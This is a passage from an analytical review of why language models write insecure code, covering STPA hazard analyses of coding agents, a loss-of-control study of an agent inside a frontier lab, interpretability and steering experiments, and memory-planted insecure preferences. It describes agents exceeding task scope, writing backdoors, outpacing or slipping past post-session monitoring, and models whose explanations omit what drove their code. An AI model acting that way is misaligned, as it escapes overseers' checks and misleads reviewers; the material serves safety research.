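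In that step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe control action to the scenarios that could cause it. The controller may have broken down, received an unsafe command from another controller, or used a flawed control algorithm. Its process model may also be wrong. Leveson and Thomas list four reasons: the feedback was incorrect, the controller misread or ignored correct feedback, the feedback didn't arrive in time, or the design never included it. For example, a brake controller might conclude that an aircraft has stopped because the wheel speed briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The analyst also looks for cases where the controller sends the right command but the system doesn't carry it out. To cover security as well as safety, the analyst asks how an adversary could cause each of these flaws, such as by faking the feedback.

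### Earlier analyses of Codex and other language models

OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, the model behind the first version of Copilot. The paper includes a hazard analysis that cites Leveson's work and examines risk factors in using Codex to generate code. Khlaaf and four co-authors describe the fuller method they developed in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022).

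That method is closer to traditional risk assessment than to STPA. Analysts rate each hazard's severity, rate its probability on a five-level scale from "frequent" to "improbable", and combine the ratings into an index that helps them decide which hazards are worth controlling. The standard severity categories didn't cover the harms that language models can cause, so Khlaaf and her co-authors wrote new ones. These cover risk areas including misaligned behaviour, poor documentation, defence, law and the environment.

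Rating a hazard requires some knowledge of what the model can do, so they also proposed testing models against increasingly demanding specifications. Some of these restrict information flow, for example by requiring that secret inputs not affect anything an outsider can observe. The obvious implementation of Django's password check, from the SusVibes benchmark, breaks such a rule because its response time reveals which usernames exist.

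Khlaaf acknowledges that human experts have to interpret and classify the results. A more basic limit, for the question of a guarantee, is that an index can rank insecure code against other hazards but doesn't explain why a model writes a given flaw. The probability rating is also hard to estimate, since the rate of insecure code varies so much with the request.

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University has applied STPA to language models. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) analyses a possible system for answering questions about military planning orders and lists 17 unsafe control actions. Only four are actions of the language model, such as giving a false answer or revealing information it should not share. The others belong to the search components, the surrounding software and the human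 user, who might fail to check the answers.

Schulker then compared this list with the metrics researchers were using for language models and found that those metrics did not measure the cyber and information security risks. Benchmarks such as CWEval and SusVibes have since filled part of that gap for code, but they test what the model or agent writes, not whether anyone reviews it.

### A coding agent at a frontier laboratory

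*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside a company that develops frontier AI. The company is a generic one constructed from public documents, so the findings do not describe any real company's practice. The analysis focuses mainly on loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. It considers ordinary software flaws only when they could contribute to loss of control.

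The analysis has six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the company integrates AI-generated output without effective independent verification, and another is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect problems and step in. The control structure has three controllers. A safety and security team can stop the agent or replace its output. A software engineer gives the agent instructions, sets its permissions and can also stop it. The agent itself writes code and runs commands, so it is both a controller of the codebase and a process that people control. Its unsafe control actions are:

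| Control action | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Write code | The agent does not write code after a valid instruction |
| | It writes code with vulnerabilities, backdoors or other harmful content |
| | It writes code before it has the complete specification |
| | It writes code after the engineer has cancelled the task |
| Run shell commands | It runs commands that go beyond the task |
| | It does not run commands that the task requires |

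The list includes failing to write code as well as writing insecure code. A model that refuses every request would therefore not count as safe in this analysis, just as it would not meet a useful guarantee.

The entry for insecure code has no context, which breaks the handbook's rule. Inverting it gives the constraint "the agent must not write vulnerable code", which only restates the goal. A version with context would be "the agent writes a function that puts a name into a page unescaped when an attacker can supply the name". Inverting this version gives a much more useful constraint, because a reviewer or tool can check whether the function escapes the name and who can supply it.

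For the last step, Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they verified. A separate instance of the model grouped these into 35 general types. They link insecure code to only one type, over-trust, in which a controller becomes too confident in the process it controls and stops scrutinising the output. Over-trust is a good explanation of why an engineer might accept insecure code, but it doesn't explain well why the agent writes it. A much better fit is the type in which output that is safe in isolation creates a vulnerability when combined with the existing system. However, they link this type to the agent *not* writing code, which looks like a mistake. They warn that the list is incomplete and that using language models may have skewed it.

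They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for harm that arises from ordinary variation when no control has failed. In one pattern, the agent's code becomes part of the project that it later reads as context, and the tests and documentation gradually come to reflect its judgement too. If it habitually leaves names unescaped, that will come to look like the project's normal style. Copilot's response to an insecure neighbouring function in 2021 suggests how strong this effect could be. In another pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code and confirms what the agent meant to do without assessing the code independently.

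Automated monitoring may not catch what the reviewer misses. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that runs after the agent's session ends, so a warning can arrive when the code is already in the codebase. However, Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and have not confirmed that any of these patterns occur in practice. They also note that other analysts could reasonably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

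### Four routes to an exploitable welcome function

Suppose a website contains the welcome function, which an agent wrote. An attacker can supply the name, and no code on the site escapes it. STPA's last step suggests four ways the site could have reached this state.

The agent may never have learned where the name comes from. The caller might have been in another repository or not yet written, so the feedback the agent needed did not reach it or did not exist. This could be common, since the vulnerabilities that Risse and colleagues studied all depended on facts outside the function.

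The agent may have had a false belief about the source. For example, it may have relied on a comment that the sign-up page removes dangerous characters from names, although a developer deleted that step a year ago. The agent could also have misread correct evidence, for example by assuming that a variable called `safe_name` had been made safe when it had not. An adversary can create false beliefs by planting misleading comments.

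The agent may have had a correct process model and not acted on it. The flaw is then in the control algorithm. Kabanov's audit of failures on SusVibes found cases of this kind.

Finally, the code may have been safe when the agent wrote it, because the only caller passed the constant "Guest", which needed no escaping. Months later, another programmer or agent added a caller that takes the name from the page's address. The unsafe control action in this case is the later change, and whoever made it probably didn't know that the function relied on the name being harmless.

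More training would help with some of these routes much more than others:

| Cause | What training could do | What has to come from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown source | Teach the agent to look for callers, ask the user or escape by default | Access to the callers, or an answer from the user |
| False belief | Teach it to check comments and names against the code | Evidence from the running site, such as a test that submits a script as the name |
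| True belief, no action | Teach it to escape any text that an attacker could supply | No new facts, but a check can catch the failures that remain |
| Later change | Teach it to write code that relies on fewer assumptions | A new check whenever the function or its callers change |

Training is the most natural remedy when the agent has the right information and doesn't use it, although some failures would remain.

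Escaping by default seems to solve the problem of the unknown source, and for security alone it often does. But the default can break the program. Suppose that half of the sites that ask for a welcome function store names that users typed in. The other half store short pieces of HTML written by their own staff, such as a name with a badge next to it. Both kinds of site send the same prompt. Escaping is right for the users' names, but it would turn the badges into visible code. Leaving the text alone is right for the badges, but it lets users inject scripts on the other sites. If the model escapes with probability $q$, the share of sites that get a secure and working function is

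$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $q$. Training can change $q$, but it can't improve the result, because the prompt contains nothing that separates the two kinds of site. One line of code from the caller could settle it. (The function could also take a setting that switches escaping on or off, but then whoever calls it has to know which to choose.)

Nobody seems to have measured how much insecure code comes from each of the four causes. The list may also be incomplete, since STPA depends on what the analysts think of. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an SEI exercise that tested this. A blue team used STPA-Sec, the security version of the method, to defend a swarm of surveillance drones run by an AI agent. A red team with incomplete knowledge of the system used a modified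 version to plan attacks.

The red team devised 21 attacks. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. In one successful attack, the red team drew a drone away from the real threat by creating ambiguous signals, which the drone was designed to investigate. This was a single exercise about drones, and the outcome of at least one attack was uncertain without practical testing. Still, it shows that a team can complete an STPA analysis and miss about half of what an attacker will try.

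### The good regulator theorem

False beliefs about code would matter less if any capable model necessarily had an accurate picture of the systems it works on. A well-known theorem from cybernetics appears to imply this. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is much the same as a controller in STPA.

In their set-up, the system is in some state $S$, drawn from a fixed probability distribution. The regulator chooses an action $R$, which can depend on $S$, and the state and the action together determine an outcome $Z = \psi(S,R)$. A regulator is "good" if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

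$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z) \log P(z)$$

Conant and Ashby also assume that the regulator is the simplest one that achieves this minimum. They conclude that its action is a function of the state, $R = h(S)$.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes produces outcome $z_1$ and sometimes $z_2$, and that $z_1$ is at least as common overall. The regulator could instead always produce $z_1$ in that state, which would make the overall distribution more uneven and reduce its entropy. With two outcomes, for example, going from a 60–40 to a 70–30 split lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. A regulator that minimizes entropy must therefore produce only one outcome in each state. Several actions might lead to that outcome, but the simplest regulator always picks the same one.

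"Model" in the title means only the function $h$. Let $S$ be the source of the name in the welcome function, and let $R$ be the choice of whether to escape it. If a programmer always escapes the name, the browser always treats it as text. The entropy of the outcome is then zero, so the programmer is a perfect regulator, but $h$ is a constant and contains no information about where any name comes from. Low entropy doesn't imply security either, because the outcome is just as predictable on a site where every name is an attack and nobody escapes them.

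The theorem's assumptions also don't describe a language model. The regulator's action can depend on the full state of the system, while a language model may receive only a prompt. The theorem covers only regulators that have already reached the minimum, but coding models are far from perfect at producing secure and working code. Pretraining doesn't reward any outcome on a website. If it favours an accurate model of anything, it is a model of how programmers write, including how often they forget to escape a name.

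John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made similar criticisms in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proved a stronger version. His regulator receives partial information $X$ about the system and has to compress it into a memory $M$. It then learns which of many tasks it faces, and acts. If the tasks are varied enough that any two different probability distributions over $S$ require different actions in at least one task, an optimal regulator must keep the whole distribution $P(S \mid X)$ in $M$, because it can't know in advance which part it will need.

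This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, and resembles the position of a language model, which learns from its training data before it receives any request. But the memory needs to keep only the distinctions that affect success on the tasks. If developers score a model on whether its code works, it can score well without tracking which inputs an attacker controls. Even a perfect $P(S \mid X)$ leaves the source of the name uncertain if $X$ doesn't reveal it.

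In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind drop the requirement of perfection. They prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs close to optimally under a large set of changes to that environment. The result covers only decisions that do not alter the parts of the environment that matter for the reward, which excludes most of what a coding agent does. *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), their later paper with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, shows how to recover a predictive model of the environment from the choices of an agent that pursues goals over many steps. The recovered model is more accurate if the agent succeeds more often and can handle longer goals. An agent that looks only one step ahead need not have such a model.

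These theorems assume that an agent performs reliably, which is what is in question for security. A language model using SVEN, for example, wrote noticeably less secure code after only a change of wording. The theorems therefore can't show that it had an accurate internal model of security, though it may have had one and used it badly. The 2025 result also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, which an agent that can't see the caller can't do.

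### Whether "controller" and "process model" are only metaphors

One could object that a program that predicts tokens isn't trying to keep a website safe, and that calling some pattern in its activity a "belief" about a caller is only a figure of speech. This objection has some support in the handbook, where Leveson and Thomas say that control involves purposeful decisions to achieve goals. In practice, an analyst may also "explain" every insecure function by inventing a false belief.

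STPA can be useful without assuming that a controller understands anything, however. Leveson and Thomas describe the control structure as a functional model, which shows what commands and information the parts of a system can send one another. The brake controller's belief that the aircraft has stopped is a value that its software calculates from the wheel speeds. Many industrial controllers store their beliefs about how a process behaves as three numerical settings.

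A coding agent meets this standard. It reads files and test results, and its edits depend on what it reads. If showing it the caller changes whether it escapes the name, then something inside it carries information about the caller, and "process model" is a reasonable name for that. Similarly, Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs that it updates. The beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's description as much as to the system. By that standard, we can reasonably describe a model as having beliefs about its callers, but the description is not evidence that those beliefs are detailed or correct.

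The controller description fits less well when a model completes a single function and can't look anything up, because the model gets no feedback from the process it affects. STPA can still represent such a model, and the most important finding would be the missing feedback.

Language models differ from the controllers that engineers usually analyse. Given the same inputs, a brake controller should send the same command every time, but a model may escape a name in one sample and not in the next. An unsafe control action can therefore occur by chance, even if the process model hasn't changed. Carlucci and colleagues found that STPA needed little adaptation for a coding agent, but they had to override FRAM's assumption that technology's performance varies little.

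Engineers design a brake controller's process model and can read its contents, but nobody designed a language model's process model. The language model's output alone may not show whether it failed to represent the danger or represented it and generated the insecure code anyway. Distinguishing the two requires experiments on the model's internal activity.

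## Experiments on what models know about security as they write

Researchers can test whether a language model internally represents the security of code by recording its activity as it processes code, and by changing that activity to see whether the code it writes changes. They can also ask the model about code it has just written. The results affect which remedies make sense. If a model represents a flaw internally but writes it anyway, a small intervention or a check may be enough, while a model that doesn't represent the flaw needs more training or more information about the system.

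### Concepts as directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at that token is a list of numbers called an activation vector. The open model Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. Each layer uses the current vector and those of earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the current vector. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

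Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. The usual way to find one is to collect two sets of examples, $D_+$ and $D_-$, that differ only in the concept. The direction $v$ is the difference between their average activations at some layer:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} a(x)$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for secure code and (1, 1) for insecure code. The direction would be (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), because whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. Any other difference between the sets remains, so if the secure programs are usually longer, the direction will partly represent length.

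Cosine similarity measures how far a particular activation $a$ points along the direction:

$$\cos(v, a) = \frac{v \cdot a}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert a \rVert}$$

It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for a security direction in open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. From CyberNative, a synthetic dataset, they took more than 400 pairs of vulnerable and corrected snippets for each of Python, C++ and Java. They showed a model both versions of a snippet, labelled (A) and (B), and asked which one it chose, without mentioning security. They then added each answer in turn and recorded the activations. The direction is the average difference between the activations after the secure letter and those after the insecure one. The secure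 snippet was (A) about half the time, so the effect of the letters themselves cancels out. Using more than about 50 pairs barely changed the direction.

### A security signal in the middle layers

In Llama 3.1, the activations for secure and insecure answers separated clearly around layer 15, and much less in early and late layers. The directions for different programming languages were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.95 between Python and C++ and 0.58 to 0.88 between Python and Java, depending on the model.

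Wendlinger and colleagues also made a direction for whether code works, by adding subtle bugs to correct programs. It was almost unrelated to the security direction in the general-purpose models, with a similarity below 0.1, and somewhat related in the models specialised for code, at 0.19 to 0.44. The security direction therefore reflects more than whether code works.

The researchers compared the activation at each token with the security direction to find out whether models detect flaws as they write them. Their example is a password-hashing function in two versions, one secure and one using MD5, an old and broken hash function. The three tokens most aligned with the direction were all in the secure version, and the three least aligned were all in the MD5 version. They conclude that models are "often aware" of vulnerabilities as they generate insecure code.

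The paper offers little evidence that the signal appears often. It gives one pair of functions as an example and doesn't report what share of insecure programs showed the signal, or how often it appeared in secure ones. The example also has a simpler explanation. MD5 is often described as insecure in writing about security, so a model could associate the name with insecurity without representing what the function protects. MD5 is still fine for checking whether a file was accidentally damaged in transit, so it would be useful to know whether the signal disappears when MD5 is used that way.

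The activations also carried some information about the type of flaw. A simple classifier tried to sort insecure snippets into four groups, such as memory errors and poor input checks. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, rose from about 0.4 in the first layers to 0.72 in layer 14. (The paper says that these distinctions emerge in layers 20 to 25, but the classifier scored below 0.5 there.)

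### Steering with SCS-Code

Once researchers have a direction, they can add it to the activations during generation:

$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha v$$

The later layers then compute the next token's probabilities from the altered vector. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the secure side and a negative one towards the insecure side. Wendlinger and colleagues used this to build SCS-Code, which adds the Python direction at one layer for every token of the prompt and the output. It needs no retraining and almost no extra computation.

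In one example, Llama 3.1 had to complete a program that records a share purchase in a database. With the direction subtracted, it pasted the user's text into the SQL command, which allows SQL injection. With the direction added, it passed the values separately.

The researchers tested six models on 91 tasks from the CodeGuard+ benchmark, using unit tests for function and two static analysers for security:

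| Secure-and-correct rate | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6% | 33.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% | 49.7% | 52.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3% | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.9% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 42.2% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

Adding the direction helped every model, though StarCoder2's gain is within the margin of error. On CWEval, the four models tested gained 1 to 3 points, and the best reached only 20%. Some training methods did much more damage than adding the direction. SafeCoder reduced CodeLlama's secure-and-correct rate on CWEval from 19% to under 5%, mostly because the programs stopped working.

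Steering Llama 3.1 more strongly, with $\alpha = 3$, made a slightly larger share of its programs secure, but more programs failed their unit tests, and the share that were both secure and correct dropped just below that of the unsteered model. Steering also had no effect on some flaws. In the log injection tasks, nearly all of the steered Llama 3.1's programs worked, but none were secure.

Any disturbance might change a model's output, so the researchers also steered Llama 3.1 with five random vectors of the same length. These gave an average rate of 49.0%, against 49.7% without steering and 52.9% with the security direction, so the direction has an effect that random vectors don't. But most of the gain came from more programs working. Among working programs, the secure share rose only from 61.5% to 61.9%. The effect on security was clearer in DeepSeek-Coder, where that share rose from 60%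 to 65%, but that test did not include random vectors.

### Retraining selected neurons with GoodVibe

Thang and colleagues looked for individual neurons instead of a direction. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer outputs, together with the weights that produce it. Their method, GoodVibe, first asks the model to judge whether a snippet is secure, by answering 0 or 1. It then calculates how sensitive the model's error $L$ is to each neuron's weights $\theta_i$, averaged over $N$ snippets $x_n$ with correct labels $y_n$:

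$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial L(x_n, y_n)}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

GoodVibe selects the 50 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, freezes everything else, and trains those neurons on secure code. Neurons that behave alike share the same update. This leaves about 1.9 million parameters to train, compared with an average of 9 billion in the six models tested.

They compared GoodVibe with retraining the whole model and with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model's weights without picking out neurons. The table averages their results for each model. (The averages they print themselves differ by up to 2.5 points.)

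| Programs judged secure | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 33% | 57% |
| Whole model | 85% | 86% |
| LoRA | 86% | 75% |
| GoodVibe | 88% | 78% |

These gains look far larger than those from steering, but the test was easier to pass. A small language model judged each program, and the test requests came from CyberNative, the dataset that also supplied the training examples. Thang and colleagues checked general coding ability on a separate benchmark, so the scores don't measure how many of the secure programs worked.

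One of their examples also shows that the judge could be rewarding code that is safer but doesn't do what the request described. The request was for a program that copies a long string into a short buffer, and it included the explicit statement that this "will cause a buffer overflow". The retrained model added size checks that prevented the overflow.

Thang and colleagues think of the selected neurons as internal controls that apply security knowledge the model already has. When they told the retrained models to write code "in a secure manner", the Java average rose by almost 5 points, but the C++ average fell by almost 5. The drop fits their view poorly, because if the neurons were a general control for security, asking for secure code should not have made the C++ code worse.

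### Which parts cause insecure code

GoodVibe's scores measure a kind of causal effect, estimating how a tiny change to a neuron's weights would affect the model's judgement of a finished program. But a neuron that matters for judging code may matter little for writing it.

The retraining results don't show that the selected neurons were responsible for the flaws either. A developer can stop an attack on the welcome function by cleaning the name in the caller, even if the mistake is in the function. Similarly, training some neurons can compensate for a problem that began elsewhere. LoRA and full retraining were about as effective overall without selecting any neurons, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the training data. The method also can't show that security is concentrated in certain layers, because it always selects 50 neurons from every layer.

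Different experiments support different claims about a direction or a neuron:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Activations differ between secure and insecure code | The activations contain information that correlates with security |
| Adding a direction makes the code more secure | The direction can influence the code |
| Removing it from a run that wrote secure code makes the code insecure | The model was relying on it |
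| Copying activations from a secure run into an insecure run fixes the code | The difference between those activations was enough to produce the flaw |

The evidence from password hashing belongs in the first row, and SCS-Code's steering belongs in the second. Subtracting the direction may look like the removal in the third row, but it is different. Removal would take out only as much of the direction as the activation contains:

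$$a \leftarrow a - \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Subtracting a fixed amount can push the activation well past that point, to values the model may never produce by itself. Subtraction lowered the share of secure programs by 6 to 8 percentage points in four models and had almost no effect in the two Llama models. Most of the analysis of awareness used Llama 3.1, so the signal is best documented in a model where subtracting it made little difference at the standard strength.

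The direction had a much stronger effect on the original multiple-choice question, where adding or subtracting it around layers 13 to 15 often changed which snippet Llama 3.1 chose. A direction can thus strongly affect which of two programs a model picks without much influencing the program it writes.

### Insecure code with a warning attached

Evidence about what models recognise can also come from their output. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave seven older tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, the same 81 requests for Python programs, taken from a set adapted from the 2021 Copilot scenarios. They checked every program for 12 types of weakness, using CodeQL for six and GPT-4o for the rest. They found at least one weakness in 73% of the programs from Amazon's CodeWhisperer and in 85–90% of those from each of the other tools.

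Morkonda and colleagues say that language models can identify vulnerabilities in code they have written themselves. Their data gives this some support, because GPT-4o reported 60 flaws in the 81 programs it had generated. Some of these may be false alarms, which were common when Dai and colleagues used language models as detectors. Morkonda and colleagues also told GPT-4o to act as an expert and listed the six weaknesses to look for, which is much more help than a model gets while writing code.

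They also note that a model sometimes labelled its own code insecure in a comment, such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" They give no count of these comments.

A similar comment appears with one of the most common flaws they found, a web application with its debug mode switched on. Debug mode helps programmers find errors, but it can let an attacker run code on a public server. Some programs contained a line like this:

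```python
app.run(debug=True)  # Set debug=False for production
```

The comment is correct, and the setting may be harmless on a programmer's own computer. But the model has no information about where the program will run, and the comment gives the condition under which the code becomes dangerous. As Morkonda and colleagues suggest, it would be safer to leave debug mode off and explain how to turn it on. CodeWhisperer never turned it on, so this default can be changed.

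The model generates the warning comment after `debug=True`, so the comment shows that the model linked the setting to a risk once the setting was in the text, but not that it did so beforehand. Programming tutorials also contain lines like this with the same warning, and a model could reproduce both together.

### Remembered preferences

Some assistants store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. If a programmer switches off a security check while debugging and tells the assistant to remember this, the preference may still be stored when the programmer starts on something else. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, tested the effects of such stored preferences in ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok.

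For each of 194 coding tasks in five languages, researchers told an assistant to remember a preference for an insecure practice "for ease of debugging". They then asked for the code three times in separate sessions, without repeating the preference. In one case, ChatGPT used the secure hash function SHA-256 when it had no stored preference, and the outdated SHA-1 when it had one. Across the assistants and languages, the average rate of vulnerable code rose by between 2.7 and 50.3 percentage points. Neither rewording the request nor adding up to 14 harmless preferences to ChatGPT's memory reliably removed the effect.

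Chen and colleagues also compared a stored preference with the same words in the user's prompt, and counted how many vulnerable programs came with a warning. These are the results for Python:

| | ChatGPT: vulnerable programs | Of these, with a warning | Gemini: vulnerable programs | Of these, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 53.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% | 13.9% |
| Stored preference | 64.0% | 27.6% | 70.3% | 15.2% |
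| Preference in the prompt | 61.3% | 67.4% | 62.0% | 57.5% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 69% for what should be the same figure as ChatGPT's 64%.)

With stored preferences, the share of vulnerable programs that came with a warning went up slightly. The share of all programs that were vulnerable and had no warning also grew, from about 41% to 46% for ChatGPT and from 47% to 60% for Gemini. Chen and colleagues say that stored preferences weaken the tendency to warn, because warnings increased by fewer percentage points than vulnerabilities did. That comparison is misleading, since the warning rate is already a share of the vulnerable programs.

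Suppression did happen in individual cases. One task asked for code that loads data with `pickle`, a Python tool that can run an attacker's commands if the data is malicious. Gemini wrote the same vulnerable code with and without a stored preference for `pickle`, but it explained the danger only without the preference.

The prompt results show that warnings are a poor measure of what a model can recognise. ChatGPT and Gemini wrote warnings several times as often when the prompt included an insecure preference as when it included no preference. Their weights were the same in both cases, so the low warning rate without a preference can't mean that they were unable to recognise the risk.

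A model's explanations also don't reliably show what caused its code. Chen and colleagues had planted the preferences themselves, so they knew what had changed between the two conditions, but only 2.3% of ChatGPT's answers and 10.3% of Gemini's mentioned a stored preference. An answer could also mention a preference without following it. In one, ChatGPT noted in a comment that the user preferred to check signatures with an ordinary comparison, which can leak information through its timing, but wrote the secure comparison anyway.

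Finally, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models behind the two assistants, to find anything in a preference that might lead to insecure code. They used 29 preferences for GPT-4o and 28 for Gemini, all of which had led the assistant to write vulnerable code that it didn't write without them. Each model flagged every preference it was given. The test contained no harmless preferences, so a filter that flagged everything would have done equally well.

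Another result is harder to dismiss. For similar tasks, adding a general request to consider security risks reduced the average rate of vulnerable code from 53% to 29% for ChatGPT and from 54% to 20% for Gemini. The request gave no details about the flaw or the fix, so the models must already have had what they needed to write the safer version. (ChatGPT's code also passed its functional tests less often, 62% of the time instead of 78%.)

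### Unused knowledge or a shallow signal

These experiments could mean either that the model's knowledge of security has too little influence on the code it writes, or that the signals researchers measure are too shallow to count as knowledge.

For well-known flaws, the first reading is well supported. The models in the memory study could often avoid a flaw after a vague reminder. In one of ChatGPT's answers, the comment "Use with caution" came before a dangerous call to `eval`, which runs text as code, so the warning can't have been a reaction to the finished call. Coding agents have also named a defence in their plans and then left it out of the code. In a hazard analysis, these cases suggest a problem with how the model chooses its actions rather than a gap in its process model. A stored preference complicates this, because an assistant should normally follow the user's wishes. The preference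 may have been sensible during debugging but now be out of date.

The internal measurements support this reading less well than the behaviour does. Wendlinger and colleagues found their direction by having a model choose between finished programs, and it may represent something vaguer than security. When they added three times the usual amount of it while Llama 3.1 answered a question about planning an event, the answer put more emphasis on a safe location and on complying with local rules. This is only one example, but it would fit a direction for general caution. The modest gains from steering are also evidence against the idea that a model has all the knowledge it needs and SCS-Code only has to amplify it. They don't rule the idea out, because adding one vector at one layer is a crude way to make a model use its knowledge.

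No experiment has properly tested either reading on flaws that depend on context, such as the one in the welcome function. A good experiment would give a model the same request with two callers, one that passes the constant "Guest" and one that takes the name from the page's address. If the activations differed just before the model wrote the code that puts the name into the page, they would contain information about the caller that isn't in the function's text. If removing that difference made the model stop escaping the attacker's text, the model would have been using that information. A model that only reacted to suspicious words like "MD5" would not pass this test.

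Even if the first reading is right, there is a limit to what better use of knowledge could achieve. Let $u$ be the share of a model's programs that are insecure, and let $k$ be the share of those whose flaw the model could recognise and fix. If the model always acted on what it knew, and never added new flaws in the process, the insecure share would still be

$$u(1-k)$$

If $u$ were 40% and $k$ were 75%, for example, 10% of programs would remain insecure. None of these studies measured $k$ for code that a model writes without being prompted about security, and $k$ is probably lower for flaws that depend on the rest of the system.

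## Mathematical arguments against an unconditional guarantee

A model could write a smaller share of insecure programs if it made better use of what it knows, but an unconditional guarantee requires that it never write one, whatever the prompt. The tests described so far refute the guarantee only for the models they covered, and a future model might do better. An argument against the guarantee for every possible model has to be mathematical. It could start from how models choose tokens, what algorithms can decide, how prompts change a model's behaviour, or what testing can show.

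### A positive probability for every program

At each step, a model computes a score $z_i$ for each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a whole program is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. The tokens can spell any program, including the unescaped welcome function. If the software samples from the full distribution, every prompt can therefore lead to insecure code, and the unconditional guarantee is false.

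The argument is valid, and training can't get around it, because training only replaces some finite scores with others. But the argument doesn't show how large the probability is. If a function has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1%, the function has a probability of $10^{-100}$, so nobody will ever see it.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines a more useful quantity for harmful text in general, and the same definition works for insecure code. It is the total probability of all bad outputs of at most $L$ tokens:

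$$H_L(x) = \sum_{\substack{|y| \le L \\ y \text{ insecure}}} P(y \mid x)$$

The total probability of generating an insecure program can be substantial even if each such program is very unlikely, because there are so many of them. One secure answer shows only that the model can produce that particular answer.

Even a small total becomes important when a model answers many requests. If each request independently leads to insecure code with probability $p$, the chance of at least one insecure program in $n$ requests is

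$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each request independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing insecure code, the chance of at least one insecure output in 10,000 requests is $1 - 0.9999^{10000}$, or about 63%. With 50,000 requests, it is over 99%. To keep the chance at 1% over 10,000 requests, the rate would have to be about one in a million.

Most products discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and greedy decoding discards all but the most likely one. The argument as stated doesn't apply to either, because some programs then really are impossible. (Computer arithmetic has a similar effect, since ordinary 32-bit numbers round anything below about $10^{-45}$ to zero.)

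A guarantee requires the impossible programs to include all the insecure ones. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that, under certain conditions, discarding every token below a high enough probability threshold removes all tokens that could not occur at that point in real text. Insecure code occurs in real text, so this result does not help rule it out. The paper also points out that if a model gives a bad token a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can remove the bad token without also removing the good one.

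*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) shows how top-p sampling can remove a valid word. The method keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. After the words "My name", GPT-2 gave "is" a probability of 96%, so with $p = 0.95$ the method would remove "was". Suppose a model is about to insert the name in the welcome function, and gives the unescaped variable 96% and the escaping call 4%. Top-p sampling with the same setting would make the function insecure every time, or secure every time if the percentages were reversed.

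Truncation can rule out a flaw for prompts where the model already gives the secure version a much higher probability. An unconditional guarantee would require that gap after every prompt, at the token where the secure and insecure versions diverge. Copilot fell far short of this in 2021, when even its highest-ranked suggestion was often vulnerable.

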